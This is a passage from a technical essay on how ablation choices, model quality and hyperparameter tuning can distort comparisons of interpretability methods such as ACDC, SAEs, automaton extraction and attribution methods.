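Here $\bar{m}_C$, $\bar{m}_M$ and $\bar{m}_\emptyset$ are the average scores of the circuit, the full model and the empty circuit. The subtraction also makes the result depend on the ablation in another way. Circuit B averages 2.25 and the full model averages 2.5. If the empty circuit averages 0.5, B's score falls from 90% to 87.5%. If it averages −0.5, as it might when resampling supplies wrong answers, B's score rises to 91.7%.

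A high average can also hide poor agreement on particular prompts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses the same kind of ratio and reports a score of 0.956 for the hand-found IOI circuit under mean ablation, yet this circuit reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. When the model picks the wrong name, the circuit usually picks the right one, so it doesn't match the model's behavior on those prompts.

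### How the choices affected a comparison of methods

Besides changing the score of a single circuit, these choices affected an influential comparison of circuit discovery methods. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, which starts with the model's full graph and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it substitutes the activation from a corrupted prompt. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge.

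The team compared ACDC with two existing methods that they had adapted. Subnetwork Probing (SP) learns by gradient descent which nodes to keep. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) estimates each node's importance from gradients and keeps the top $k$. For each of five tasks, the team took a circuit from earlier work as the correct answer and checked which of its edges each method found and how many other edges the method included. ACDC did best on three tasks, and they called it the optimal algorithm overall.

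ACDC selected edges, but SP and HISP selected nodes. To score all three on edges, the researchers gave SP and HISP every edge that connected two selected nodes. This can make a perfect score impossible for SP and HISP. Suppose the true circuit consists of the edges A→C and B→C, and the model also has an unused edge A→B. A node-based method must select all three nodes to get the two correct edges, so it also gets A→B, which ACDC can leave out.

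This was a defensible way to convert nodes to edges, but it put the methods compared with ACDC at a disadvantage even without a coding error. Conmy and colleagues also compared the methods by scoring nodes, which they described as less appropriate for ACDC but more appropriate for the other methods.

The correct answers caused another problem, which also affected ACDC. Two of the five tasks used tiny transformers that a program called Tracr had compiled from known algorithms. One of them, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the share of tokens so far that are "x". To do this, an attention head needs each token's position, which it gets through an edge from the input.

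With zero ablation, cutting this edge removes the position information and the model fails, so the edge belongs in the circuit. With resampling, the replacement comes from another prompt, where the third token is still in third position, so nothing changes and the edge is unnecessary. Conmy and colleagues included the edge in the correct answer, but their methods searched with resampling or an approximation of it. ACDC therefore lost points for leaving out an edge that made no difference in its own test.

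Miller and colleagues reran the comparison on the two compiled models, changing SP and HISP to work on edges and defining the correct circuit by resampling. All three methods then recovered it perfectly. Conmy and colleagues had already reported that ACDC recovered the compiled circuits perfectly when it patched with zeros, which also makes the search use the same kind of patching as the definition of the correct circuit.

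The reanalysis turns one of ACDC's three wins, on a compiled model that reverses a sequence, into a tie. It does not show that the other two wins, on IOI and a task about comparing years, were wrong. The compiled models are also so small that a three-way tie at 100% is little evidence of which method would do best on GPT-2. But the GPT-2 tasks also used the conversion from nodes to edges, and their reference circuits came from studies with their own ablation choices, so the 2023 ranking is weak evidence about the ideas behind the three methods.

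### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

Since the 2023 comparison, researchers have run more of the competing methods on edges, but a method that selects edges can still be scored on nodes. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, distinguish two ways to test a selected set of edges. Edge-level evaluation keeps only those edges. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. If a circuit includes one of a head's 50 outgoing edges, edge-level evaluation keeps that one and source-level evaluation keeps all 50. According to Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies evaluate at the level of components.

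The team used ACDC to extract circuits from five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for the task of copying a word from earlier in a random sequence. They used five conditions: four word-frequency bands, from rare to very common, and a mixture. Three extractions per condition in each model gave 75 circuits. They tested the "universal core", the edges that appeared under all five conditions. Its accuracy was 0.12 to 0.62 at edge level but 0.51 to 0.99 at source level. The gap grew from 22 percentage points in the smallest model to 85 in the largest.

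These gaps are for the core, an incomplete circuit. The complete ACDC circuits had average edge-level accuracies of 0.88 to 0.96 in the four larger models, so source-level evaluation could have added at most 12 points to their scores. It inflates accuracy most for circuits that are missing many edges, so it can hide the differences that a comparison of methods is meant to find.

Source-level scoring gives a method that spreads its edges over many components an advantage over one that concentrates them. The largest Pythia model in the study, for example, has about 400 components and 80,581 edges. In the extreme case, a method that chose one arbitrary outgoing edge from each component would select only about 0.5% of the edges, but source-level evaluation would keep the whole model, so the tiny circuit would appear to be perfect. Real methods are less extreme than this.

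The direction of the error is hard to predict. Keeping extra edges raised accuracy on the copying task, but on IOI, Miller and colleagues got higher scores from the stricter edge-level test. These results use different measures, accuracy and the logit difference recovered, and only the second can exceed 100%. Even so, no fixed correction converts node-based scores into edge-based ones.

Makou and colleagues' work on input variation also raises a problem for scoring a circuit by its overlap with a reference, as the 2023 comparison did. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared only about 39% of their combined edges on average, and circuits from different bands shared about 37%. Yet the circuits largely worked on each other's inputs, and edges found in only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own. As a check, the researchers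 trained small models to use two separate mechanisms, and in the same tests, those models' circuits failed to transfer. If several circuits are equally good, a method can find one of them and still score lower because it didn't find the reference.

Under resampling, they saw a slight advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points for edges on their own band. They attribute it to resampling because it was not statistically significant under mean ablation and almost vanished under zero ablation. This seems too confident. Zero ablation reduced the larger models to near-chance accuracy, which left little room for any advantage to appear. Under mean ablation, the estimated advantage in the three largest models was bigger, at about 5 to 7 points, but too noisy to be significant.

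In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether the replacement value changes which circuit looks better. They ran four discovery methods, compared circuits of equal size from the same method, and measured how often the circuit with the better faithfulness score agreed less with the full model's answers on new prompts. For EAP-IG, a method that estimates the importance of edges from gradients, they scored the same circuits under each replacement value on four language-model tasks. This happened in 24.4% of pairs under resampling, 37.6% under zero ablation and 46.2% under mean ablation.

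These figures show that changing the replacement value often reorders circuits. They do not show that resampling is the best choice, because Geng and colleagues also used resampling to measure agreement on the new prompts, which gave the resampling score an advantage. In 100 selected pairs with the wrong order, the team restored some of the full model's activations outside the circuits, and this corrected the order in 96. They tried up to 50 sets of activations per pair, which made success easier, but they counted a set only if it also worked on held-out prompts.

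The ranking of two methods can also reverse between studies. In the study by Makou and colleagues, EAP-IG circuits of the same size as ACDC's had accuracies of 0.02 to 0.15 in the four larger models. In the study by Geng and colleagues, EAP-IG circuits agreed with the full model more often than ACDC's on IOI (98.1% against 94.7%) and on all ten tasks with known circuits. The studies used different tasks and models, which may explain much of the reversal, but they also used different rules for turning EAP-IG's edge scores into a circuit. Makou and colleagues kept the top-scoring edges, which they note can leave disconnected pieces, while Geng and colleagues used an extraction step tailored to each method.

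### A dispute over context length

Choices in evaluation code can also look like bugs. In one forum exchange, a researcher used separate code to try to reproduce the reported scores of SAEs that a developer had released for GPT-2 Small. One score was the model's prediction loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. A good SAE should barely raise this loss.

The model's normal loss was about 3.3. The researcher's code gave 5.95 for an SAE near the start of the model and 4.29 for a deeper one, much worse than the developer had reported. A loss of 5.95 corresponds to choosing among about 380 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 at a loss of 3.3. But the two sets of results agreed on how many latents were active, so the problem was not simply that someone had loaded the wrong files.

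Both suspected a bug. The researcher thought it equally likely to be in either person's code, and the developer put the chance of a simple bug at 80%. They considered padding tokens, activations from the wrong layer and a different text dataset as possible causes. Switching to the developer's dataset did not help. At one point the developer suspected a bias term that the two programs handled differently. Correcting for it improved some SAEs but failed on others.

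A third person found that the developer had trained and evaluated the SAEs on passages of 128 tokens, while the researcher had evaluated them on passages of any length. The reconstructions became much worse beyond 128 tokens. The researcher reproduced the developer's results after limiting passages to that length.

Both measurements were correct. The short passages show how well the SAEs perform on the task they were trained for, and the long ones show how they perform on ordinary text. The researcher's own SAEs, trained on a Pythia model, did not deteriorate on long passages. One possible reason is that GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position, while Pythia encodes positions in a way that extends better to long texts. Another is that the researcher trained on passages of varying length. The result of comparing the two training recipes could therefore depend on the maximum length,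 which many papers would report only in an appendix, if at all.

The two also calculated reconstruction error differently, because only the developer divided the squared error by the variance of the activations. Both averaged over the entries of the activation vector, whereas the usual definition sums over them. The vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small and 512 in the Pythia model. If an SAE on each model has an average error of 0.1 per entry, the totals are 76.8 and 51.2, so the first is 50% higher.

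Dividing by the variance matters during training as well. The developer's training objective had the form

$$\frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x)} + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the last term penalises active latents. If all activations double in size, the first term stays the same but the penalty doubles. Activations often grow in later layers, so the same $\lambda$ would push the SAEs there towards fewer active latents. Someone who trained a rival SAE without this division but copied the value of $\lambda$ would be using a different penalty. (Searching for a good $\lambda$ is a matter of tuning, and belongs to $T$.)

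### Choices that change the question

Two implementations that give different results may both be correct, because they may be suited to different questions. Miller and colleagues take this view of zero and mean ablation. In their view, a researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name should use zero ablation, while mean ablation is right for one who takes it as given that a name comes next and wants to know how the model picks the correct one. In X-Proportion, whether the edge that carries position information belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task.

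If this is right, the true gap $\Delta$ between two discovery methods depends on the question. A method could be better at finding circuits that are faithful under zero ablation and worse at finding circuits that are faithful under resampling. A researcher who reports only one of these results has made a true claim, but a narrower one than "method A finds more faithful circuits". *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, accordingly supports several ablation methods and reports the result for each.

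Some implementation choices don't define different questions. Miller and colleagues say that a circuit specified as edges should be tested at the edge level, and one specified at particular token positions should be tested at those positions. By that standard, evaluating a set of edges at the source level is a mistake, because it tests a larger circuit than the one the researcher proposed. The number of prompts used to compute a mean doesn't define a question either, because a smaller sample only gives a rougher estimate of the same mean.

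The reply also doesn't justify using different ablations for search and scoring. Conmy and colleagues could reasonably have counted position information as part of X-Proportion's task or left it out. But they searched with resampling and scored against a zero-ablation circuit, which penalised methods for results that were correct under resampling.

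## How the quality of the explained model affects the comparison

An extraction method can get a misleading score because of the model it explains, even when its code is correct and its settings are sensible. A network that learned its task badly may have real irregularities, and a good method will reveal them. When an explanation scores badly, the fault may therefore lie with either the method or the model. Lee and colleagues call this ambiguity the "blame problem".

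### Fidelity and task agreement

An explanation's fidelity (agreement with the explained model) can differ from its task agreement (agreement with the correct answers). If a network classifies 85% of strings correctly, an automaton that copies it exactly has 100% fidelity and 85% task agreement, while an automaton for the true language has 85% fidelity and 100% task agreement. If a researcher scores both against the correct labels, the second automaton scores 15 points higher even though it describes the network less accurately.

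When there are two possible answers, an explanation is correct if it agrees with the network where the network is right, or disagrees where the network is wrong. For a network with accuracy $a$ and an explanation with fidelity $F$, the task agreement $T$ therefore lies within these limits:

$$|a + F - 1| \;\le\; T \;\le\; 1 - |a - F|$$

When $a = 1$, both limits equal $F$, so scoring an explanation against the correct labels gives the same result as scoring it against the network's outputs. When $a = 0.85$, an explanation with 90% fidelity could have any task agreement from 75% to 95%. Scoring against the labels is a metric error, part of $E$, but it distorts the score only when the network departs from the intended rule.

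A network can depart from the rule and still get good test scores. Lee and colleagues pasted shapes and pictures of dinosaurs onto textured backgrounds and scored attribution methods by the share of the attribution that fell inside the pasted object. In the balanced version, every object appeared equally often on every background. In the imbalanced version, some objects appeared mostly on particular backgrounds, so a network could use the background as a shortcut. For a convolutional network, DeepLIFT's share fell from 0.944 on the balanced images to 0.522 on the imbalanced ones, probably because the network had started to use the backgrounds and DeepLIFT correctly attributed its output to them. Test accuracy did not reveal the problem, because it was higher on the imbalanced images (0.925 on average) than on the balanced ones (0.862).

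The same results can favor different methods depending on the standard used. With a vision transformer trained on the imbalanced images, DeepLIFT placed 0.575 of its attribution on the object and Integrated Gradients placed 0.491, so DeepLIFT did better if attribution should fall on the object. But Lee and colleagues also suggest using these results to see how well a method separates models that rely on the object from models that rely on the background. By that standard Integrated Gradients did better, because its share on the object fell by 0.184 between the two versions and DeepLIFT's by 0.133. Deciding which method was more accurate would require measuring how much the transformer used the background, for example by swapping backgrounds and recording how its predictions changed.

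### Automata from networks with perfect validation scores

One possible remedy is to test only networks that have learned the task perfectly, but it is hard to tell which networks have. *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy* used clustering to extract automata from three types of recurrent network trained on the Tomita languages. A second-order network, which multiplies its input and hidden state together, gave stable automata 8 times out of 10, an LSTM 6 times and a plain recurrent network 5 times.

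When the researchers instead stopped training after five consecutive epochs at 100% validation accuracy, the success rate fell to 4 out of 10 for the LSTM and 3 out of 10 for the plain network. They could still extract automata from the second-order network, but these automata had far more states, and simplifying them did not always produce the smallest correct automaton.

The samples are small, and a difference as large as 8 against 5 out of 10 would arise by chance about a third of the time if the two network types were equally good. The researchers also counted any extraction that took longer than 1,500 seconds as unstable, which mixes slow extractions with wrong ones. Still, the drop after early stopping is plausible, because networks could reach perfect accuracy on the validation strings, which had at most 50 symbols, and still differ a lot on longer ones. On test sets with strings of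 up to 400 symbols, the LSTM's average accuracy was between 60% and 80%, depending on the language, while the second-order network's was at least 98.5%. An automaton that described the LSTM faithfully would have to reproduce its errors.

L\* and clustering handle such irregularities differently. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* points out that each separate state in an L\* automaton is justified by a concrete input to the network. So if the code is correct, the 200 or more states that Dave and colleagues got for Tomita 5 reflect distinctions that the networks made. Clustering with $k$ groups can't return more than $k$ states, so it can produce a simple automaton even when the network behaves irregularly.

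The large automata may still be unfaithful overall. Weiss and colleagues found that long counterexamples often made the automaton grow enormously without generalising well. An automaton could include a hundred real exceptions and still predict the network's outputs badly on new strings.

Dave and colleagues measure stability as the spread of the automata's accuracy over ten seeds. This measure has a similar problem, because the networks' own accuracy varied too. On Tomita 6, even without deliberate early stopping, the standard deviation of the networks' accuracy was 0 points for a second-order network, 16 for the LSTM, 24 for a GRU and 26 for a fourth type. A method that copied every network exactly would have the same spread and look unstable.

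Clustering's advantage on the bracket languages also depended on the type of network. For the second-order network, the standard deviation was between 0.5 and 3 points with either method. Testing only that network would have given much less reason to prefer clustering.

The master's thesis *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* reached the opposite ranking. It argues that network training inevitably biases any comparison of extraction methods. To limit this bias, it used only networks with over 99% training accuracy and over 85% test accuracy. On these networks, L\* clearly beat clustering in speed, accuracy and how often it recovered the exact target automaton.

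The filter may explain part of the disagreement. But the thesis also used larger networks (50 to 150 hidden units) and a different clustering procedure, so the two studies can't show how much the filter mattered. Filtering also narrows the claim, since a ranking based on nearly perfect networks may not apply to imperfect ones like those Dave and colleagues included.

### When two networks behave alike

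Two networks that give identical answers can still produce different rankings of attribution methods. Lee and colleagues ran their test of conflicting features, where one feature cancels another, on both hand-built and trained networks. The table gives the mean squared error of the attributions, with the standard deviation over five trials.

| Method | Hand-built networks | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
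| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 ± 0.013 | 0.068 ± 0.022 |
| LIME (lasso version) | 0.092 ± 0.022 | 0.113 ± 0.030 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 ± 0.040 | 0.061 ± 0.023 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 ± 0.040 | 0.060 ± 0.023 |

Shapley value sampling, which averages a feature's effect over many orders of adding the features, beats DeepLIFT on the hand-built networks. That lead disappears on the trained networks, where DeepLIFT is ahead by 0.007, well within the variation between trials. There is stronger evidence of a reversal between LIME and DeepLIFT. LIME leads by 0.083 on the hand-built networks and trails by 0.052 on the trained ones, and both gaps are large compared with the variation between trials.

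Lee and colleagues suspect that the wiring of the hand-built networks is responsible. When two features conflict in these networks, hidden units are pushed to zero, where their gradient is also zero, so gradient-based methods assign no importance to either feature. Training probably spreads the cancellation over many units, some of which stay active.

A small example shows how this can happen. Let $x$ be a feature between 0 and 1, and let $c$ be a switch that cancels it when $c = 1$. Here are two networks that do this:

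$$f(x, c) = \max(0,\, x - 2c), \qquad g(x, c) = \max(0,\, x) - \max(0,\, x + c - 1)$$

Both $f$ and $g$ return $x$ when $c = 0$ and 0 when $c = 1$, so they give identical results on every valid input. For the input $x = 1$, $c = 1$ and a baseline of zero, the sum inside the brackets in $f$ moves from 0 to −1 and the unit's output stays at 0, so DeepLIFT gives both features 0. In $g$, the first unit's output rises by 1 when its input rises by 1, so its multiplier is 1. The second unit's output rises by 1 when its input rises by 2, so its multiplier is 0.5. DeepLIFT therefore gives $x$ a score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and $c$ a score of −0.5. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores as DeepLIFT on both networks. Shapley values depend only on the outputs for different combinations of features, so they are 0.5 for $x$ and −0.5 for $c$ in both networks.

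The hand-built networks had no prediction error, but their wiring is unusually difficult for gradient-based methods, so results on them may not apply to trained networks. The trained networks are more realistic, but they had a mean squared prediction error of 0.160 on this task, which makes the known answer less reliable for them. Testing only one kind of network would have hidden one of these problems.

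Changing the model doesn't always change the ranking. Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned two versions of a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. One version did this more reliably than the other. They measured how much of the attribution went to the trigger word, and five methods ranked in the same order on both versions. But the gap between the best and worst methods was 0.96 on the more reliable version and only 0.084 on the other, so a small test on the less reliable version could easily have missed the differences.

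### Varying the training settings

Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, studied the effect of training on a much larger scale, using an existing collection of 30,000 small image classifiers with 4,970 parameters each. The classifiers shared one architecture and random seed, but their creators had chosen the other training settings at random. The team applied four attribution methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM.

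For a given image, they measured how much a change in a training setting altered the prediction and how much it altered the explanation. To measure the distance between two explanations $e$ and $e'$, they used a similarity function $k$, called a kernel:

$$d(e, e') = k(e, e) - 2k(e, e') + k(e', e')$$

The distance is zero when the explanations are identical. They measured the distance between predictions in the same way. A setting might affect the explanation directly or by changing the prediction. To separate these two effects, they shuffled the predictions, recomputed the explanations and checked which relationships remained.

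In the best-performing classifiers, the prediction had less influence on the explanation than in weaker ones. For some methods, a training setting directly influenced the explanation much more than the prediction. Karimi and colleagues consider this a defect because they think a training setting should not affect the explanation at all. It would be a reason to distrust a method meant to explain only the prediction. But $f$ and $g$ above give the same predictions by different computations, so a method meant to describe the computation can reasonably give them different explanations.

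A researcher who uses weak classifiers to save computing time may be testing interpretability methods on the models whose explanations follow predictions most closely, and the scores may not carry over to the better classifiers that people deploy. It is unclear how far this applies to modern networks, since the classifiers tested were tiny and all had the same architecture.

### The Feature-Guided Analysis replication

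For one rule extraction method, one measure of quality depended heavily on the explained model and another hardly at all. The method, Feature-Guided Analysis, extracts rules that link a network's internal activations to a feature of the input, such as a pedestrian in a photograph. It records the activations of chosen layers on many inputs and trains a decision tree to predict from them whether the feature is present. Each path through the tree gives a possible rule, such as "if neuron 15 is at most 0.68 and neuron 9 is at most 0.34, the feature is present". The method considers only paths that end in pure leaves, where every training example fits the rule.

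Feature-Guided Analysis was originally tested by its inventors on a network that tracks the centre line of a runway (TaxiNet) and on an object detector for driving. In *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) set out to replicate the results. The original code was not public, Boeing owned the runway images, and the inventors had not shared their retrained object detector, so the team reimplemented the method by adapting a related tool and used two other datasets.

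One dataset was MNIST, which has 70,000 images of handwritten digits. The features were single digits and groups of digits, such as "circle" for 0, 6, 8 and 9. The other dataset contained microscope images of three types of lymphoma, cut into small patches. Only whole images had labels, so the team kept the 442,398 patches that a published network classified with over 95% confidence, and apparently used its classifications as labels. Before building the trees, they also removed inputs that the explained network misclassified. Both steps bring the labels closer to the network's outputs, which makes the scores easier to interpret but leaves the method's handling of a network's mistakes largely untested.

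For each feature, the team kept the rule that covered the most training examples. Precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that have the feature, and recall is the share of inputs with the feature that satisfy the rule. In the main replication, average test precision was 99.6% on MNIST and 99.4% on lymphoma, compared with 76.7% and 74.3% in the two original tests. Average recall was 60.3% and 46.1%, compared with 61.9% and 32.1%.

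The improvement in precision is partly an artefact of one TaxiNet feature, which had 0% precision and a rule that only five training images satisfied. Formica and colleagues excluded this feature when they compared the lowest precisions but included it in the average. Without it, the TaxiNet average is about 83.6%, and MNIST's lead shrinks from 23 percentage points to 16.

The team then varied the network, the training data and the features. The first four rows of the table show averages over all features, and the last two show results for individual features.

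| What varied | Test recall | Test precision |
|---|---|---|
| Three MNIST architectures | 60.3–82.3% | 99.6–99.8% |
| Lymphoma network without and with dropout | 46.1–84.0% | 99.4–99.6% |
| Seven MNIST training splits | 74.9–85.4% | 99.3–99.6% |
| Five lymphoma training splits | 67.4–90.1% | 97.5–99.7% |
| MNIST digit groups (ten best and four chosen by shape) | 70.7–97.9% | 98.9–99.7% |
| Pairs of lymphoma types | 58.8–85.6% | 99.1–99.7% |

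Formica and colleagues conclude that the choice of network, training data and features significantly affects recall but has a negligible effect on precision. Much of this difference follows from the method's design, because every rule comes from a pure leaf and so has 100% precision on the training data, whatever the network. When a leaf contains thousands of examples, precision on new data is likely to stay close to that. Changing the network then mainly changes how many examples the leaf covers, which is recall. The original tests had only 450 and 4,000 images, so a leaf could more easily be pure by luck, which may be why their precision was lower.

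The effect of the training data on recall is hard to separate from ordinary variation between training runs, because the team trained only one network per split. For one experiment, they had to retrain one of the MNIST architectures to suit an older version of their software. Recall for "circle" rose from 50.3% to 70.7%, and average recall over the four digit groups they had chosen by shape rose by about 12 points, from about 74% to 86%. The seven training splits differed by a similar amount, 10.5 points on average over all features. The effect of the architecture is also hard to separate from variation between runs, although the 38-point gap between the lymphoma networks seems too large to be mostly noise.

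Formica and colleagues also suggest that the networks don't reason as people do, because digit pairs such as 1 and 6 had higher recall than lookalikes such as 9 and 6. This pattern may instead come from a limit of the method. Each score comes from a single leaf, so a network could detect circles well and still get low recall if the tree divides the four digits that contain them among several leaves. On the first MNIST network, recall for "circle" was 30%, roughly what a rule would get if it covered one of the four digits and little else.

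### What to report about the models

Researchers who compare methods should report how long they trained the models, why they stopped, and how accurate the models were on test data and on harder inputs, such as longer strings. If they discarded some networks, they should give the rule they used and the number that failed it, since a ranking may hold only for networks that pass. Separate scores for each type of network are more useful than one overall average, which would hide a case like the second-order networks of Dave and colleagues.

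When an explanation can make predictions, as a rule or automaton can, researchers should report its fidelity to the model separately from its agreement with the task. For attributions, they should state whether the known answer comes from how the model was built or from the task it was supposed to learn.

Researchers should use every method to explain the same set of independently trained models and report the difference between methods on each model. If one rule-extraction method had explained the weakest MNIST network in the replication and a competing method had explained the strongest, their recall could have differed by 22 points even if the methods were equally good.

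## How limits on hyperparameters can reverse a ranking

Even with correct code and well-trained models, one method can rank above another because the researcher found better settings for it. This is the tuning term, $T$. Researchers can't try every setting, so they must limit the search. They can do this in three ways, which have different effects.

A researcher training SAEs might limit her hyperparameter search in three ways. She might try only a few configurations. She might search too narrow a range of sparsity penalties, although values outside it would take about as much memory and time to run. Or she might cap the number of latents or training tokens, because a larger SAE or a longer run needs more memory or time. Other extraction methods have similar caps, such as a maximum number of clusters, rules or perturbed samples. Running more trials helps with the first limit but can't make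 up for settings excluded by a narrow range or a cap.

### Trying too few configurations

Suppose method A scores between 0.70 and 0.80, depending on its configuration, and method B between 0.50 and 0.90. All scores within each range are equally likely. A researcher tries $n$ random configurations of each method and keeps the best one for each.

If one configuration scores at most $x$ with probability $F(x)$, then all $n$ do so with probability $F(x)^n$. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) uses this to derive the expected best score for any continuous distribution. For scores spread evenly between $a$ and $b$, it comes to

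$$a + (b - a)\frac{n}{n+1}$$

| Configurations tried | Expected best of A | Expected best of B | Chance that B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.700 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 55% |
| 3 | 0.775 | 0.800 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.791 | 0.864 | 96% |

On average, A leads when one configuration of each method is tried, they tie with two, and B leads with three or more. Even with three each, A still wins a third of the time. A is the better choice for someone who can run only one trial, but it would be wrong to conclude from one configuration of each that A is better when both are well tuned.

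In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) found a ranking that reversed as the tuning budget grew. They tried 50 random configurations each of logistic regression and a convolutional network for sorting film-review sentences into five classes. Logistic regression had higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about 10 configurations, but the network had higher expected accuracy for larger budgets.

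Readers usually can't tell where on such a curve a published result lies. The team checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference. Of these, 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% reported how many configurations the authors had tried, and only 8% reported the range they had searched.

### Estimating the effect of the budget

A researcher doesn't have to repeat the whole search to draw this curve. Dodge and colleagues estimate it from the scores of a single random search. Sort the $N$ scores from lowest, $v_{(1)}$, to highest, $v_{(N)}$. The estimated best of $n$ trials is

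$$\hat{V}_n = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n\right]$$

The bracketed term is the probability that $v_{(i)}$ is the highest of $n$ scores drawn with replacement from the list.

For five scores of 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85, the estimate at $n = 1$ is their mean, 0.70. At $n = 2$ the weights are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, and the estimate is 0.764. At $n = 3$ the estimate is 0.796.

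Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that these estimates tend to be too low. They proposed an unbiased alternative, which averages the best score over all sets of $n$ different trials. For the five scores above and $n = 2$, it gives 0.780. The original estimate is lower because it also includes "pairs" that consist of the same trial twice.

This difference can change a ranking. If the rival method has nothing to tune and always scores 0.77, it ranks above the tuned method under the original estimate but below it under the unbiased one. Tang and colleagues found a similar reversal in a simulation based on real results from two document classifiers. With 25 trials, the original estimator on average ranked the wrong classifier first for budgets of 20 to 25.

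Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, still recommend the original estimator. It varies less between searches, and in their simulation it was closer to the true value on average. In a test on two real classifiers, it also led to the wrong choice less often, but the better classifier led at every budget, so the test didn't cover curves that cross. Crossing curves are where the original estimator's bias is most harmful, because the bias is larger for methods with widely spread scores and so favors methods with steadier ones. If the curves might cross, the safest course is to run many more trials than the budget of interest, because the two estimators then nearly agree.

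Both estimates also need error bars. Tang and colleagues found that 95% confidence intervals from the bootstrap, a standard method, contained the true value only about 70% of the time for a budget of 20, even with 50 trials. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) provides confidence bands that don't have this problem. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) extrapolates the curve beyond the trials the researcher ran. This predicts the results of more trials within the same hyperparameter range, but not outside it.

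### Searching too narrow a range

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, showed that two reasonable hyperparameter search ranges can lead to opposite conclusions. Their example compares optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. They first repeated a well-known image-classification experiment that tuned the learning rate but left the Adam optimiser's other settings at their defaults. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reached a higher test accuracy than Adam. When they also tuned $\epsilon$, a constant in Adam's formula, the two optimisers performed about equally well. The confidence intervals did not reveal this problem because they reflect variation between runs, not the choice of range. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019) had already overturned the same published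 ranking by widening the search.

Cooper and colleagues call this "hyperparameter deception", although the researcher may be entirely honest. To define it, they imagine a demon that can run any searches it likes and delete any results it dislikes, with an expected computing time of at most $t$. Let $p$ be the claim that one method beats another. Write $\mathcal{B}p$ for "the researcher concludes $p$" and $\Diamond_t$ for "the demon can bring it about within time $t$". A way of drawing conclusions is safe if

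$$\neg(\Diamond_t \mathcal{B}p \wedge \Diamond_t \mathcal{B}\neg p)$$

In words, the demon can't be able to lead the researcher to $p$ and also be able to lead her to its opposite.

The defence they propose is to run $K \times R$ random trials, split them into $R$ groups of $K$, and conclude $p$ only if every group supports it. They prove that this is safe when

$$R \ge \sqrt{\frac{t\,e^{\gamma K}}{K}}$$

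Here $\gamma$ limits how much the allowed search distributions can differ, so that no setting is more than $e^\gamma$ times as likely under one as under another. If one search range leaves out settings that another includes, this ratio is infinite and the proof does not apply. The guarantee therefore covers disagreements about how often to sample each region, but not about where the range should end.

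Cooper and colleagues set the range for $\epsilon$ in a separate step. Adam did best at the high end of the values they had tried, so they shifted the range upwards until Adam's performance began to fall. They then ran 200 trials per optimiser and used a looser version of the defence, which takes majority votes among small random samples of the results. In 78.8% of the votes, SGD was not better than Adam. A researcher would accept that conclusion if they required 75% agreement, but would draw no conclusion if they required 80%.

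The final range for $\epsilon$ was $10^{10}$ to $10^{12}$. Adam divides an average of recent gradients by $\sqrt{v} + \epsilon$, where $v$ tracks the size of the squared gradients. When $\epsilon$ is that large, $v$ has little effect and Adam becomes almost the same as SGD with momentum, so the wider range let Adam match its rivals partly by making it behave like one of them. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) treats the search range as part of the optimiser, and on that view "Adam with $\epsilon$ near its default" and "Adam with any $\epsilon$" are two different competitors. Similarly, in automaton extraction, clustering no longer groups anything when there are as many clusters as distinct hidden vectors.

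Widening the range can also make good settings harder to find when the number of trials is fixed. Suppose good settings make up 20% of a narrow range. Ten random trials then have an 89% chance of finding at least one. If the researcher makes the range four times as wide and the new part contains no good settings, their share falls to 5% and the chance falls to 40%. She would need 44 trials to get back to 89%. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) makes the same point with two search ranges for one optimiser, one inside the other. With enough trials the wider range can't do worse, but for any particular number of trials either range may give the better result. A range that is too wide or too narrow for the number of trials can therefore weaken a baseline without anyone noticing.

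### Capping the size of a method

Suppose the quality of two rule-extraction methods depends on the number of rules, $k$, as follows:

$$q_A(k) = \frac{0.80\,k}{k + 5}, \qquad q_B(k) = \frac{0.95\,k}{k + 20}$$

A improves quickly and levels off near 0.80, while B improves slowly and levels off near 0.95. The curves cross at $k = 75$, where both score 0.75. If the researcher caps both methods at 50 rules to save time, A scores higher, 0.727 to 0.679. With a cap of 200, B scores higher, 0.864 to 0.780. Repeating the comparison at 50 rules would give the same wrong ranking each time.

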